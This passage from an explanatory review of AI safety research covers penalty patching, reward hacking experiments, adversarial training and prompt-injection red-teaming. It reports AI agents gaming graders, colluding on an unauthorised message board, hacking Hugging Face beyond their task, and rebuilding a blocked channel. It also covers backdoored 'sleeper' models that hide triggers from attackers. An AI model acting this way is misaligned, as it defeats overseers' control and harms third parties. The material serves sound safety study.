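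A learner that doesn't always take its best option has the same problem. When a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, removing one action leaves the ratios between the other actions' probabilities unchanged. If an agent takes a harmful action 60 per cent of the time, a close substitute 30 per cent and a harmless action 10 per cent, banning the harmful action raises the substitute to 75 per cent and the harmless action to only 25 per cent.

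Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur when three conditions hold. First, the AI is searching for something that meets a criterion, so when one route closes it tries the next. Second, the setting is too rich for designers to list all the close substitutes. Noughts and crosses, by contrast, is simple enough for anyone to check that no other square plays the role of the centre. Third, the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. Designers of chess programs have one, because the rules settle which final positions are wins, so they don't have to keep patching the definition of winning.

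A commenter on a later post by Armstrong, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, gave a real example. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko's search led to using warships as the tenders, and these could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to slow the exchange, but Lenat wrote that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile. People find similar substitutes when a law bans something profitable.

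Christiano largely agreed with Yudkowsky's argument but thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises a fixed goal minus a few improvised penalties, because such a design looked doomed for many other reasons. He expected reasonable people to work on other designs. Yudkowsky replied that they might disagree about whether advanced AI systems will pick the highest-scoring option from a rich set. He bet that even agents designed to do what their overseers would approve of would choose this way once someone worked out the details.

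Reinforcement learning from human feedback falls between the two positions. No one writes down a fixed goal, but training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The harder developers optimise, the more closely the system resembles the one in Yudkowsky's example.

### Armstrong's reply

In *Emergency learning*, Armstrong accepted that an AI told to maximise reward while avoiding a list of bad actions would find a dangerous action missing from the list. He proposed that the AI instead treat the list as examples to learn from. An AI that still avoided only the listed actions would have overfitted, meaning it had memorised the examples without learning what they have in common. An image classifier trained on enough photographs of cats can avoid this error and recognise a cat it has never seen. Armstrong hoped that an AI could learn to recognise bad behaviour in the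 same way.

He illustrated this with a cleaning robot that rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase. Its designers add a patch that forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too, and later add patches for red, mauve-turquoise and black cloisonné vases. A robot that treated the patches as evidence could work out that it shouldn't break vases at all. Even the ban on white vases requires some learning, since the robot must apply it in every room and every kind of light.

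Armstrong wanted AIs to generalise much further than this. Given patches against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying a drunk person's orders, an AI might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any set of patches could make an AI generalise that far.

For the AI that moves a strawberry onto a plate, he proposed five categories of examples:

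| Category | What it contains | How the AI should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The AI succeeds or fails while the person is sober, rested and free from influence | Accept the reward as given |
| Dubious | The person presses the button by accident, while drunk or in a hurry to go home | Use a score from −1 to 1 for how legitimate the reward was |
| Extreme | The AI gets the person drunk, distracts them or tampers with the button | Count it as negative, although the reward arrives |
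| Hypothetical | Someone describes a case in which the AI threatens or kills the person | Count it as negative |
| Properties | General facts about good and bad behaviour | Use them to guide the learning itself |

Armstrong thought it might be too dangerous to let a superintelligent AI take part in creating the examples. A simpler version of the AI would take part instead, and the superintelligent one would learn from the recordings.

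He also saw a weakness in his comparison with cats, since an AI that has seen only black cats may not recognise a white one. He pictured all possible behaviour as a space with many dimensions and good behaviour as a compact region inside it. People's negative examples would not surround that region closely, and they would probably differ in only a few ways, because people have limited intelligence and imagination. A fence can keep in a sheep but not a bird, because the bird can also move upwards. If behaviour varied in 50 yes-or-no features and people's examples varied in only five of them, the examples could cover at most 32 of about a quadrillion combinations.

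The properties are Armstrong's attempt to deal with this. Developers would tell the learning process that its examples cover few dimensions, and choose the method best suited to finding a compact region from such examples. He admitted that even the best method might not be good. Other properties are warning signs. An AI that uses different approaches on different people is probably manipulating them. So is one whose behaviour doesn't depend on the task, since it may be planning to hack the person whatever they ask for. These signs are more promising than single examples because they could catch a manipulation nobody had imagined, but Armstrong didn't explain how to build them into a learning algorithm.

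### Which rule the examples teach

In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky argues against relying on examples of bad behaviour. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated to describe chemically. He thinks "low-value" is even more complex. If an AI already had every relevant dimension of human values, developers could tell it to do a task without doing anything of low value. If it didn't, human-made examples labelled "not what we meant" would be unlikely to cover all the dimensions, and the problem would return whenever the AI gained new options. He would rather have the AI choose among strategies that people have approved than among all strategies except the banned ones, though this restriction would also rule out useful strategies that nobody had thought to approve.

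This objection is strongest against a learner that starts with no knowledge of people. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about poison, theft and manipulation before anyone gives it feedback, so an example may only need to point to a concept it already has. Armstrong also mainly wanted to rule out manipulation and seizures of power, which is a narrower aim than teaching all of human values. But a system can recognise a concept without acting on it, and Yudkowsky's argument still applies to harms that people haven't put into words.

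In the comments on Armstrong's post about patches, tristanm argued that when several rules fit the data, a neural network tends to find a fairly simple one. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so a network would tend to learn it. Another commenter answered that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from button presses" will often be the simplest rule that fits. Someone who appears to be Armstrong agreed, and added that he no longer really agreed with his own post.

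Armstrong's categories partly meet this objection. In the extreme examples, someone presses the button but the label is negative, so the button rule no longer fits. But another simple rule, that an action is good if the labellers would mark it as good, fits every example anyone could add, because the labellers produced all the labels. When they make mistakes, this rule fits the data better than the rule they meant to teach. An AI that learned it would behave well as long as it couldn't fool or control the labellers. Armstrong asked whether an AI could learn from patches without simply learning to manipulate the human, and more examples of the same sort wouldn't answer that question.

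In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner doubts that ordinary training produces a reward optimiser, meaning an agent that would reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. He imagines an agent that gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, which is also the only red object around. Selecting agents for high reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mainly pursue other things.

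If Turner is right, "reward comes from button presses" is a less alarming rule, because an AI could know the rule and still not care about the button. But his example also counts against Armstrong's hope, because an agent that had learned to seek red objects would pass every test in which the goal was red. Turner gives a reason to doubt that an AI would learn one particular bad lesson from its training, but it could still learn many others.

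Turner also limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which strengthen actions that led to reward without planning ahead using a model of the world. He hadn't yet analysed what happens when the learner starts out as a language model, as most do now. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so further training could strengthen any reasoning about them that it produces. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the researcher and writer Gwern disagreed with Turner more broadly, arguing that a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target.

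Substitutes don't depend on the outcome of this dispute, since the Road Runner agent didn't have to want reward to find its corner.

### What training has taught language models

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tests whether a penalty learned on one kind of task carries over to another. In Shen's tasks, an agent can succeed within the rules but earns more reward by breaking them. In one, the agent completes computing jobs and may make a limited number of requests to an outside service. Exceeding the limit breaks the rules but produces more real work, and so more reward. The instructions state the limit, and software records every action, so a violation still counts even if the agent later corrects it.

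Shen trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, with reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model only for its work made it more productive but also made it break more rules, including on tasks where Shen hadn't seen it do so before training. Even when tasks that rewarded rule-breaking made up only a quarter of the training mixture, the model broke the rules for profit in 97.9 per cent of attempts at the outside-service task after 128 training updates.

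Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty, λ, from the reward for any run that contained a violation. In theory, the best policy obeys the rules when

λ > best reward from breaking the rules − best reward from obeying them

If the best honest run earns 0.6 and the best dishonest run 0.9, the penalty, λ, must be greater than 0.3. Shen set it at 1. This calculation assumes that the software catches every violation. If it caught only some, the average penalty would be λ times the share caught. With λ = 1, the software would then have to catch more than 30 per cent of violations.

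The penalty also reduced violations on unfamiliar tasks. Shen trained one model with the penalty on tasks about limited resources and another on reward alone, then tested both on 32 new tasks in which the required evidence changed as they worked. For example, a test report might stop being valid once the agent had edited the product. The model trained with the penalty finished 89.1 per cent of runs without a violation, compared with 53.1 per cent for the model trained on reward alone. Both completed all the actual work. The penalised model also adjusted when Shen gave it wider permissions, so it hadn't just learned to avoid anything that had once led to a penalty.

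This is good evidence for Armstrong's view that a learner can generalise from examples of bad behaviour. But Shen's task was easier than Armstrong's because the instructions spelled out the rules. The model had to learn to obey them but didn't have to infer unwritten ones. Even so, about one run in nine failed to finish without a violation. When Shen applied the penalty to a model that had already learned to break the rules, it only partly removed this behaviour.

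In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested a broader form of instruction. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, a written constitution of five rules, including one never to game an evaluation. They trained the model on invented documents describing the rules, then on sample answers, and then by reinforcement learning, with another AI model judging whether it followed the rules.

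Afterwards the model cheated less on new, short written tasks that mentioned an exploitable grading method, so the rule against gaming evaluations had carried over to them. One task asked for a thank-you note that would be scored by counting words such as "grateful". But the rule did not carry over to software tasks in which the model worked as an agent, taking many steps with tools. It cheated on these about as often as before. Their tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating.

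Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of new coding tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it didn't reduce the cheating. They still cheated less than the original model on the short written tasks. Explaining the rules made little difference, since models whose constitution derived the rules from a deeper value also learned to cheat. AI monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' cheating than of the original model's.

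Anthropic reported a similar result in November 2025, in a study of reward hacking in production training. Safety training with chat-style prompts improved the model's behaviour in chat but not on agentic tasks.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why chat behaviour might not carry over to agents. In a typical safety question, a model reads in a few sentences that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent in that position would see colleagues arranging lunch, a cheerful email about the new version, a fire safety policy and a list of files. It would have to notice the opportunity itself and act by issuing commands instead of choosing between yes and no. They argue that alignment training has the same weakness as these tests, though they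 call their evidence preliminary and the question open. In Armstrong's terms, chat examples can cover thousands of topics but barely vary in length, in the tools available or in how much the model has to work out for itself.

A learner may also learn to behave well only during tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that training against scheming had reduced covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Khursheed and colleagues note that the effect weakened only slightly when the models were trained further to improve their abilities. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, so it is unclear from the study how much of the improvement would remain when they thought nobody was checking.

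Examples can teach a general lesson, but it may come from the conduct that training rewarded, regardless of what developers told the model about that conduct. Models that learn to cheat on coding problems sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to prevent this in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model was then trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating, and the wider misbehaviour appeared anyway. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes cases in which cheating developed into concealment or pretending to be aligned, and some of this survived later safety training.

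### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Each agent had to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that would prove it had succeeded. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from the AI evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

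Many of the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. In their written reasoning, they described the attack as outside the scope of their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat. METR counted 533 agents that were active during the attack and had already been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90 per cent of them joined quickly. A few agents elsewhere in the records called the hacking unethical and left. Most of the agents that joined could already identify a violation but lacked the disposition to act on the rule.

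The agents also looked for substitutes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within about four hours they had a general way to obtain flags without solving their tasks. But they had read a published description of the test and expected the scorer to reject flags obtained this way, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. METR concluded that their main motive for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they expected, so the extra work did not improve their scores.

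The agents also found a way around a real barrier. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI's security team closed a known route to higher access and rebuilt the shared service that agents were using to communicate. The rebuild also erased an earlier message board, although the people leading the response didn't yet understand what the board was for. By 8 July, agents had set up another by a different method. This resembles Yudkowsky's pattern, except that the engineers had repaired a computer system and hadn't trained the agents to avoid anything.

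In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company names four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed:

- reward hacking
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication
- adopting goals from other agents

OpenAI found that elaborate forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training had then reinforced them, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

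The impossible tasks show a limit of Shen's result. In Shen's experiment, the agent could always finish the job within the rules, so penalizing violations made honest work the best option. An agent with an impossible task has no honest way to pass. If training rewards only passing and penalizes known forms of cheating, the agent can do well only by finding a form that isn't yet known. Rewarding it for stopping would give it another option.

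The incident makes Turner's argument less reassuring. The agents wrote at length about how the scorer would judge them, and some kept working for days after they had the right flag. They may have valued reward for its own sake, wanted to complete the task, or followed habits from training. Whatever the reason, their concern with the scorer was enough to lead them to attack another company's systems.

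The setting also mattered. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, without further training, when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

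The claims about how training contributed to the behaviour come only from OpenAI. METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose during training, and METR's three investigators had six days on site. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

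OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and began adding new kinds of examples. Some of its graders now assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. They reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so an agent that can't pass honestly still has something to gain by behaving well. OpenAI is also building training environments in which models must distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions, even when they find exposed passwords or other agents try to persuade them otherwise. These examples cover the ways the July agents went wrong. OpenAI expects that future incidents may look different, and says its priority is to develop general techniques that also work against misbehaviour it hasn't foreseen.

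## How does adversarial training work, and how far does its protection reach?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built new training examples from what its agents had done. Adversarial training tries to find such failures before they happen. Its protection depends on the attacker, because training can correct only the failures the attacker finds and any others the correction generalizes to.

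### Searching for catastrophes

Christiano's model of catastrophes, in which a judge can decide whether any transcript is catastrophic, comes with a training procedure. Before each real episode, developers would:

1. run the agent in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the judge
2. add any catastrophic transcript to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, retrain, and return to step 1
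3. let the agent act for real once the search finds nothing

This loop must end if the agent is a competent learner. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each catastrophe puts the agent at least one point behind a policy that never causes any. A competent learner can fall behind such a policy by only a limited amount before it learns to do as well. Christiano limits the number of corrections to the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes. This relies on his assumption that such a policy exists.

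The search is difficult because there are so many possible sequences. Even if the environment only sends the agent a yes or a no at each of 300 steps, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each additional step doubles the number.

Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with a second learner, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. The agent and the adversary take turns, and their moves form a transcript. If the transcript is catastrophic, the adversary gets +1 and the agent gets −1. Otherwise, the adversary gets −1. Once the adversary has failed to cause a catastrophe in a set number of games in a row, the agent moves on to a real episode.

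A run of failures by the adversary is much weaker evidence than an exhaustive search. An adversary with a 1 per cent chance of winning each game would still lose 100 games in a row 37 per cent of the time. Playing more games reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't help if the adversary has never learned to produce the kind of situation that will arise in the real world. Christiano hoped for an adversary so good that if it couldn't bring about a catastrophe, the real environment couldn't either. He saw serious problems with the method and thought it could be part of a larger solution, but not that it could work on its own.

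Let L(π, x) be the loss of policy π in situation x, D the mix of situations the system normally encounters, and S the set of situations the attacker may use.

ordinary training: min over π of the average of L(π, x) for x ∼ D

adversarial training: min over π of max over x ∈ S of L(π, x)

If a system fails completely in one situation out of a million equally common ones and works perfectly in the rest, its average loss is one millionth of the loss from a complete failure. Its worst-case loss is the whole of it. But if L measures only harm, the car that never leaves the garage has a perfect worst case. Developers therefore keep ordinary performance in the objective and add the worst case for harm, H:

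min over π of [average of L(π, x) for x ∼ D + λ × max over x ∈ S of H(π, x)]

The weight λ sets how much ordinary performance to give up for a better worst case, and the set S determines what the protection covers. Research on image classifiers mostly limits S to small changes in a picture's pixels, which makes the problem precise. Nobody knows how to write down the right S for an agent that can write, browse and run programs.

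### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a Redwood Research project, proposed by Christiano, that tried adversarial training on a task where people could easily recognise a failure. The researchers used injuries to fictional characters as a stand-in for catastrophes. They gave a language model three sentences from a story and had it write a fourth in which no character was injured.

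The language model wrote candidate sentences, and a separate classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the probability that each one described an injury. The system discarded any candidate that scored above a threshold and tried again. The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 passages of fan fiction that contractors had labelled. They then attacked it in three rounds and added the successful attacks to its training data after each round.

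In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased those passages to produce thousands more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. Most passages that had fooled earlier versions did not fool the final one.

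The training did not measurably worsen results on ordinary text. Contractors labelled 100,033 new passages and found injuries in 2,447, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of those. When raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the final classifier's choices 49.4 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference in quality.

All versions of the filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This hardly matters for a story generator because it can write another sentence, although this one had to discard more than half of its candidates. A medical chatbot that turned away a quarter of harmless questions would be much less useful.

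Most of the system's reliability came from this caution. The filter blocked anything the classifier rated as more than about 0.2 per cent likely to involve an injury, and with that threshold even the original classifier let an injury through in only about 0.003 per cent of sentences. Redwood estimated that someone checking random outputs would have to label 30,000 of them to find one failure, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. A system can therefore look extremely reliable in random tests and still fail within minutes when someone tries to make it fail.

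Redwood later said the tone of its first announcement was too positive. The team had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they fell well short. Adversarial training didn't reduce failures on random text. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and constructed a passage in which a character dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury.

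The researchers thought some of their own choices might explain the result. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so the contractors wrote borderline cases, and the classifier got little training on blatant ones. They also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so a contractor who found a trick could keep using it. They suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks and flag passages in that style more readily, without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere.

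For these reasons Redwood didn't treat the experiment as proof that adversarial training fails. The team also came to think they had chosen the wrong kind of catastrophe. The classifier failed when it didn't understand a passage, and a larger model would understand more. The catastrophes that worried them most, such as hacking into a data centre and feeding its operators false information, take skill. A model able to do that can avoid the catastrophe by not doing it, so Redwood hoped such behaviour would be easier to train away. The agents' attack on Hugging Face supports only part of this reasoning, since many of them knew they were breaking the rules when they joined in.

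In episode 17 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI alignment, Ziegler distinguished the problem of judging what a system does from that of preventing rare disasters. Redwood's experiment dealt only with rare disasters, since most people can tell whether a character in a story gets hurt. Adversarial training needs a judge that reliable, because if an attacker finds a catastrophe and the judge calls it harmless, the procedure doesn't train the agent to avoid it.

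### What happened in Go

Redwood's contractors produced a few thousand attacks over several months. In the board game Go, researchers can instead train a program to attack, and the rules determine who wins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then captured the whole ring. It won 97 per cent of its games against a strong version of KataGo, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. One of the researchers learned the strategy and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman Go programs.

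In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety group FAR.AI warned that worst-case reliability might keep lagging behind average ability as systems become more capable. Safety researchers had often assumed that this kind of weakness would disappear. If it persists, it would also be a problem for human feedback, because training pushes a policy towards its reward model's mistakes. Developers would then have to harden the reward model as well as the learner.

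In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of protecting Go programs. They chose Go because defence seemed unusually easy there. An attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well on average does not inherently conflict with playing well in the worst case, whereas theorists have proved such a conflict for some classification problems. People can also explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack.

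KataGo learns by playing against itself. After the ring attack became known, KataGo's developer set a small share of these games, initially 0.08 per cent, to start from hand-written positions that featured the attack. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker, so Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against it.

In each of the nine rounds of their second defence, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Only 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were against itself, to preserve its general skill. In their third test, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to find out whether KataGo's network design made it vulnerable.

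The table shows results against attackers that the researchers trained after each defence was in place. "Search" is the number of steps a program looks through before each move. More search makes the program stronger, and 64 steps are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | New attack | Search | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
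| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from capturing one back. Training this attacker took 6 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The separate attacker in the nine-round test used less than 5 per cent of its opponent's computing, and it still won most games when KataGo searched 512 steps. It won very few at 4,096 steps, so the nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat.

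KataGo needed little computing to learn to resist each known attack. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, which limited how many KataGo could learn from. Almost all the new attacks were variations on the ring. The differences between them look minor to a person and don't make them any harder to defend against, but each new version could beat a program that had learned to stop the previous ones. After many examples, KataGo still hadn't learned a general idea that amateurs pick up easily. Tseng and colleagues thought a large enough collection of attacks might still teach KataGo this idea, and they recommended finding ways to produce varied attacks with less computing.

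This is strong evidence that a learner can master every example it sees and still miss the rule behind them. It is weaker evidence about motives, because KataGo's training rewarded winning from the start, so it lost these games because it misjudged the board. A language model that breaks a rule it can state has a different problem, and these Go results can't show whether adversarial training would fix it.

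### GPT-Red

Defences for language models are also vulnerable to attackers who adapt. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attacks tailored to each defence defeated most of the published defences they tested. OpenAI responded by training a much stronger attacker.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this attacker, which looks mainly for prompt injections. A prompt injection is text meant to make an AI follow instructions it should ignore. For example, someone might put instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that an AI agent will read them and send out the user's private data.

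Each training game begins with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing a program. The attacker is given a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data, and can change one thing that the defender will read, such as a single search result. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on how the defender responds. Automatic checks reject attacks that a realistic outsider couldn't carry out. The defender then continues its task with the final attack included. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task.

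Requiring the defender to finish its task protects its usefulness. An agent rewarded only for resisting attacks would be encouraged to refuse to open any email, because that would stop every attack sent by email.

The attacker and defender models both learn from the result. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach, fell when the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next one. Defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against attackers that didn't learn.

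The researchers also had to keep the attacks varied. When the attacker faced a single defender, it often settled on one narrow type of attack, so the researchers gave it many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests the attacker was adapting to each opponent.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. To see whether the protection extended beyond the training data, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left out of training one dataset from each type of task and all the tasks in which an agent works on software. GPT-5.6 resisted more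 than half of the attacks in every held-out group and 89 per cent in the best one. Some test cases had faulty labels or ambiguous goals, so a perfect score wasn't always possible.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios modelled on a 2025 competition and succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that all the attacks people had written for that competition failed. GPT-Red's result is more informative because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, whereas people had written theirs for older models. The test left out the additional safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so real attacks may succeed less often than GPT-Red's did.

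The largest improvement was against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, where resistance rose from 5.2 per cent in GPT-5.1 to 95.9 per cent in GPT-5.6. The two models differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its attacks. The smaller experiments, which changed only the attacker, are better evidence that a learning attacker helps.

Wallace and colleagues wanted GPT-5.6 to keep its general abilities, and they list over-refusal among the things they tested. But they publish no result for over-refusal and no score for ordinary ability. The reward for finishing tasks gives some reason to expect that GPT-5.6 stayed useful, but the paper doesn't show how much, if at all, the added robustness reduced its usefulness.

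They also write that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on requests for harmful information. A persistent attacker can also succeed despite a low success rate per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, 17 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, since in Go, newly trained attackers beat KataGo after the old ones had stopped winning.

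Prompt injections are also only part of the danger from a strong learner. They come from someone who wants the model to disobey its user, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident had no human attacker.

### Situations that nobody can construct

Hubinger, who was then working at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, considered a failure that even a very good attacker might never trigger. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019), he begins with the easier case of a model that misbehaves at random. Suppose it has behaved acceptably at all n steps of training and will take m steps after deployment, with the same unknown chance of misbehaving at each. If every value of that chance seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure after deployment is

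m / (n + m + 1)

After a million training steps without a failure, the risk of at least one failure is about 1 per cent over the next ten thousand steps and about 50 per cent over the next million. Testing therefore gives good protection only if the model acts far less often after deployment than it did in training, which is unrealistic for a widely used product.

The formula also assumes that situations after deployment come from the same mix as those in training. A deceptive model has a goal its developers didn't intend, and it behaves well during training so that they won't change that goal. Such a model would look for differences between training and deployment.

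Hubinger illustrates this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes no one has found yet. A deceptive model could behave well unless it saw those primes in its input. The model could check them with one multiplication, but an attacker would have to find them first. If someone published them years later, the model could start to misbehave. News of events after training could also be the trigger, because an attacker can't predict those events in full detail.

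In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues later trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and found that adversarial training could hide the behaviour instead of removing it. The models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. A model penalised for misbehaving on an imitation of the trigger can avoid the penalty by no longer misbehaving, or by learning to tell the imitation from the real trigger. If the attacker never finds the real trigger, both kinds of model get the same reward. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

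Christiano's proposed answer is relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker only has to describe a dangerous situation. Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input. For example, the attacker could describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without having to produce one. An overseer then estimates how the agent would behave on such an input, and the agent receives a penalty if that behavior would be unacceptable.

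The standard for acceptable behaviour is deliberately low. An agent can meet it while making honest mistakes or failing to do anything interesting. Christiano wanted a requirement that wouldn't make a hard task much harder, so that an agent could always meet it and still be useful.

There must also be some limit on the descriptions. No agent could pass a test on "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", because the description already assumes the failure. Christiano would rule out such descriptions. Hubinger would instead weight each description by how likely it is to come true:

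estimated risk = P(input fits the description) × P(agent behaves unacceptably, given that it fits)

The attacker looks for the description with the highest estimated risk, and the penalty depends on that risk. If one input in 100,000 will contain the factors and the agent would misbehave on 90 per cent of those, the risk is nine in a million per input. An agent that handles many millions of inputs would probably fail, even though no one could have shown it the trigger during training.

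The second probability is the hard one to estimate, because the overseer can't run the agent on an input that nobody can write. The overseer would need tools that could reveal what the agent is waiting for by examining its internal workings, even if the agent tried to mislead them. Hubinger suggests making the overseer an amplified version of the agent, with people involved at least at the beginning. Such an overseer should know about any trigger the agent knows about.

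But an overseer built from a deceptive agent might be deceptive too. Hubinger suggests using an older version of the agent that the developers trust as the overseer. If it finds unacceptable behaviour, it can search the versions in between to find where the behaviour began, and the developers can retrain from just before that point. This works only if no version becomes able to deceive its overseer between two checks.

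Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxed adversarial training as a way to find attacks on Go programs faster, along with a related method called latent adversarial training, in which the attacker changes the network's internal signals instead of its input. The attacker could in principle put an agent into the state that the factors of RSA-2048 would cause, without knowing the factors. But the attacker could also put the agent into states that no real input would cause, and training the agent to behave well in those states might make it less capable without making it safer.

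## How much usefulness is lost in practice?

Researchers have measured losses ranging from almost nothing to most of a model's ability. Much of the difference comes from how developers carry out the safety training. A model that keeps its ability may still refuse harmless requests.

### Lost ability

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's score after safety training. If the score rises, the paper counts the tax as zero, whereas Leike would count it as negative.

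The largest recent losses come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate about 1,000 example responses from a safety dataset, trying three such datasets in turn. They then repeated the training with examples that the model had first rewritten in its own words.

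| Safety examples | Average score on four reasoning tests | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
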